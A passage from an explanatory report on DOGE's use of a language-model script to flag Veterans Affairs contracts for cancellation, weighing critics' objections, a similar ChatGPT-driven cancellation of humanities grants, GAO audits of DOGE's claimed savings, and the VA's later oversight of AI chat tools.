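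A case in Fahrenthold and colleagues' article shows that a match between a flagged contract and a cancelled one can be misleading. The VA reported cancelling three contracts with Barrier Free Lifts, a Florida company that maintained devices for moving patients from wheelchairs to beds, and DOGE claimed more than $250,000 in savings. The script had flagged a contract for similar work, maintaining ceiling lifts, but it is not known whether that contract was one of the company's. The company appears to have gone out of business, and its landlord said its employees had vanished around February, before Lavingia wrote any code for the VA.

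Nobody has published a comparison that matches the script's list to the VA's terminations by contract number and date. Settling whether human review caught the errors would require that comparison, the reviewers' reasons, and a count of the flagged contracts they kept. The kept contracts would be the clearest evidence that people caught the model's mistakes. ProPublica has a version of the script's list. The VA has tracked terminations in a database since April 2025, and in April 2026 it sent Congress a corrected list, which the inspector general did not audit.

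The VA has also declined to say whether it would keep using the script. In July 2025 it told the Times that it had identified 31,000 contracts it could end or reduce, about 40 percent of the 76,000 that Kasperowicz had counted a month earlier. It did not provide a list of those contracts either.

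## A badly built script, or the wrong job for a language model?

Lavingia and his critics agree that the script was flawed. They disagree about whether better engineering could have fixed it, and so about what other agencies should learn from it. Some critics object to using a language model for this work at all, while others object to the particular model or the question Lavingia asked it.

### The critics' objections

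Waldo Jaquith, the former Treasury contracting official, objects most strongly to using AI. He told ProPublica that it was "absolutely the wrong tool for this" because its answers look convincing and are often wrong, and that people should review contracts. He was slightly less absolute about prices, saying he saw no way for a language model to know whether a price was reasonable "without a lot of really specialized training". That leaves open that a model with such training might be able to judge prices.

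Cary Coglianese didn't think "off-the-shelf" models, general-purpose ones not adapted to the task, were very reliable for something this complex. He said that deciding which jobs the VA could insource takes a sophisticated grasp of medicine, of how institutions are run and of which staff are available. Most of the experts ProPublica consulted thought that using such a model with so little information about the VA should have been out of the question. Shobita Parthasarathy complained that Lavingia told the model to distinguish two kinds of support without saying which to keep. Her complaint applies to any model, because the instruction was incomplete.

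Coglianese also questioned an assumption he saw in the list of work to insource, "that contracts are almost inherently wasteful". Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica reporters, told GIJN that the mistakes were "pretty much like a guaranteed outcome" of DOGE applying technology to a political and social problem. His colleague Vernal Coleman listed questions that Lavingia's approach did not address, such as who would do the work after a cancellation and how the extra strain on staff would affect patients.

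Roberts goes too far if he means that every mistake was inevitable, since a database lookup would have prevented most of the wrong contract values. He is more convincing about the questions Coleman raised, which no one could answer just by reading a contract.

The Democrats who attacked the cuts did not reject AI outright. At the June 2025 forum, Blumenthal said that it held promise but "has to be used thoughtfully", according to ProPublica. Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* quotes him at the same event calling for "human beings looking contractors and veterans and VA workers in the eye" before deciding on cuts. Under that approach, AI would do little more than suggest which contracts to discuss. Mark Takano complained that nobody had followed up. He said that "any sane efficiency effort" would have expected the tool to find similarities between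 contracts and would have looked into them. But he was guessing that the tool had flagged the health records contract he was discussing.

### What a better model would fix

Suppose the VA repeated the exercise with a 2026 model, the full text of every contract and access to the USASpending database. Some of the script's failures would probably disappear, but others would not:

| Failure in 2025 | Would the upgrade fix it? | Reason |
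|---|---|---|
| The script sent only the first 10,000 characters | Yes | The model could read the whole contract |
| The model misread contract values | Mostly | The values are in the database |
| It flagged a contract it had no information about | Probably | It would have the text, or could report that the text was missing |
| It flagged audits that the prompt told it to spare | Probably | Newer models follow long instructions more reliably |
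| It had no basis for judging prices | Partly | The database has past prices, but similar contracts can cover different work |
| Key terms had no definition and some rules conflicted | No | The VA has to decide what it wants to keep |
| It guessed which work employees could take over | No | Neither contracts nor spending records show which staff are free |
| Lavingia's labeled corrections all favored more flags | No | Whoever runs the script chooses what to correct |

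The first fix was already available in March 2025, though not under the VA's contract. OpenAI had models that could take more than 80,000 words at once, presumably longer than most VA contracts. Looking up the values in USASpending would not have been perfect, because GAO has repeatedly found problems with the quality of the site's data, but it would not have put the same wrong value on more than a thousand contracts.

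A model that has the whole document still makes mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues on using AI to write clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent, and judged that 44 percent of those hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or care if uncorrected. The model also omitted 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information.

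*ContractEval* (2025) is closer to the VA's task than research on clinical notes, because it tested how well models identify legal risks in the clauses of commercial contracts. Larger models did not always do better, and prompting a model to reason could make its answers more concise but less correct. Models have improved much since 2025, so both studies probably understate what current ones can do. They are still a good reason to test a model on a sample of VA contracts before relying on it. That would have taken Lavingia a few days, which he felt he didn't have.

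The failures in the last three rows of the table are harder. A current model could probably flag contradictions in Lavingia's rules, but someone at the VA would still have to say which rule was meant. Staffing is partly a problem of missing data, since a model with access to personnel records could estimate whether a hospital had people to spare. But if the VA had not decided who would do the insourced work, there was no data to give the model.

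Another DOGE review also lacked definitions, with worse consequences. In March 2025 Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds humanities scholarship. Federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described the process in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which ruled the cancellations unlawful. Fox submitted a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI, and he and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh never read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Lavingia's prompt was far more detailed and at least listed things to spare, but the two reviews differed more in how people acted on the AI's answers. NEH's acting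 chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose rationales showed no connection to DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, using ChatGPT's answers alongside ratings by NEH staff, whereas the VA seems to have kept most of the contracts on Lavingia's list. The Verge Today's *Doge chatgpt grants canceled* (2026) quotes McMahon's conclusion that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", so using it did not excuse the government's conduct.

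### Wrong figures without a language model

DOGE also published bad figures that can be explained without a language model. GAO audited the Wall of Receipts, the web page where DOGE posted its claimed savings, and compared it with federal procurement records. DOGE claimed $61 billion in savings from contracts it listed as terminated, but only 43 percent of that amount came from contracts that agencies had terminated in whole or in part.

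Some of the errors were simple. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from an IT contract serving more than 700 military medical facilities. Defense officials had met with DOGE to explain the work, and DOGE had agreed to leave the contract alone, but the claimed savings stayed on the page. DOGE also reported $113 million in savings from ending leases, although its own entries added up to $53.5 million.

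GAO's detailed sample did not include VA contracts, and DOGE did not respond to GAO's questions, so outsiders don't know how DOGE produced every figure. Still, an outdated entry and a wrong sum are ordinary clerical mistakes, as was the VA's $21 billion entry for a $74 million contract action. The language model made Lavingia's list worse, but removing it would not have made DOGE or the VA check their numbers against records they already had.

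One case in the audit supports Coglianese's and Coleman's objections. DOGE claimed more than $28 million in savings on a contract to modernize a defense agency's financial management. The Air Force, which ran the contract, cut its value by that much. It then extended the contract by six months and gave the same company a new one, worth $27.4 million, to complete the same work. It did not seek competing bids, and a senior contracting official told GAO that this approach can raise costs. Neither a person nor a model could have predicted this from the text of the original contract, because the savings depended on whether the agency still needed the work.

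The VA's total contract spending did not fall either. POGO found that the VA spent $3.6 billion more from January to March 2025 than in the same months of 2024. That was too early for the cancellations to have much effect, but spending for the full fiscal year also rose, from nearly $67 billion in 2024 to more than $78 billion in 2025. The VA may have saved money on particular contracts and spent more elsewhere, as it had said it would do with the $900 million from its March cuts.

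### Could people have done the review by hand?

Lavingia's main argument for using AI is that nobody could read 90,000 contracts in 30 days. One engineer couldn't, but the VA had about 475,000 employees. At an hour per contract, the review would have needed about 560 people working full-time for a month. The people who managed the contracts already knew much of what the script was meant to infer. Complicated contracts might have needed more than an hour, and the review would have been expensive and disrupted the specialists' other work, but it would have been possible.

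A script that only sorted the contracts could have greatly reduced this work. At the same rate, about a dozen people could have reviewed the 2,000 flagged contracts in a month. This is the best argument for a tool like Lavingia's. The model wouldn't have to be right every time, but the flagged contracts would have to be much more wasteful than the rest, or staff would do as well by picking contracts at random. Nobody has tested whether they were.

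### Public code and private decisions

Lavingia also defends the script as a way to make government more open. "It would have been cool if the entire federal government used this script," he told ProPublica, saying the public could then see how the VA was thinking about cuts.

He has a point. Experts could criticize his rules line by line because he wrote them down and published them, which nobody did for the contracts DOGE picked in February. The government was much less open in the humanities case. It first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed that ChatGPT had been used, and disclosed its use only after McMahon ordered a fuller record.

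But the code showed only how the script sorted contracts. The VA has not published the list of flagged contracts or its reasons for cancelling some and keeping others. In late June 2025, Collins was still refusing to give Congress a complete list of cancellations, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Blumenthal Call for Investigation into Cancelled Contracts Impacting Veterans* (2025). POGO notes that the administration treats DOGE's internal records as presidential records, which the law can keep from the public for up to 12 years.

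Lavingia stressed that "humans are the ones terminating the contracts". If so, a contractor who lost work needed to know those people's reasons, which were not in the code. Publishing the prompt also gave contractors an incentive to put phrases like "direct patient care" in the opening pages of future contracts, whether or not they described the work.

### What the VA did next with AI

The VA had bigger plans for AI than reviewing contracts. In March 2025 a senior official wrote to DOGE about disability claims, in an email ProPublica obtained. The department received more than 2 million claims a year and took 130 days on average to decide one, but a small pilot had processed 3 percent of recent claims in under 30 days. The official wanted to raise that to 30 percent, and eventually to have only the most complex claims take more than a few days. He or she proposed to do this through AI, other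 automation and changes to how the department worked.

Judging benefits claims is in some ways a better task for a language model than choosing which contracts to cut. The law sets out who qualifies, so the VA would not have to leave the criteria to the model. The VA also has millions of past decisions to test a system against. That testing would matter more than it does for contracts, because a wrong denial could deprive a disabled veteran of income.

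The VA would not say whether it would reuse Lavingia's script, but its handling of other AI tools suggests it was slow to learn from the episode. In June 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General reported that the department had given clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, without adequate oversight or safeguards. Inspectors reviewed 135 prompts employees had shared with each other and classed 79 as clinical, mostly for writing notes or summarizing a patient's care.

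Federal rules require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it and provide human oversight. This category includes tools that serve as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health and safety. The VA applied these safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts notes. Staff used the chat tools to write similar notes, but the VA did not apply the safeguards to them. Its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility.

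Lavingia had relied on VA employees in much the same way, and the department had no good way to count the errors they missed in either case. The inspectors searched a patient safety system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI errors and the VA could not identify which records AI had helped to write. The department agreed to the inspectors' recommendations, one of them only in principle, and set a target of April 2027 for carrying them out.

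Whether a contract-cutting script would count as high-impact depends partly on the dispute over human review. If employees judged each contract independently, the model's output was not a principal basis for the decision, and the VA could argue that the safeguards didn't apply. An agency can therefore avoid testing a tool by promising that people will check its output, even if they have only a few hours to do it.

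The inspectors used Copilot Chat in their own investigation to go through interview transcripts and other documents. They evaluated their prompts and had peers review them, then checked the output against the original material. They did not use AI as the main basis for their decisions. This is close to the "thoughtful" use that Blumenthal called for, but it required people who had time to check the answers and no quota of findings to meet.
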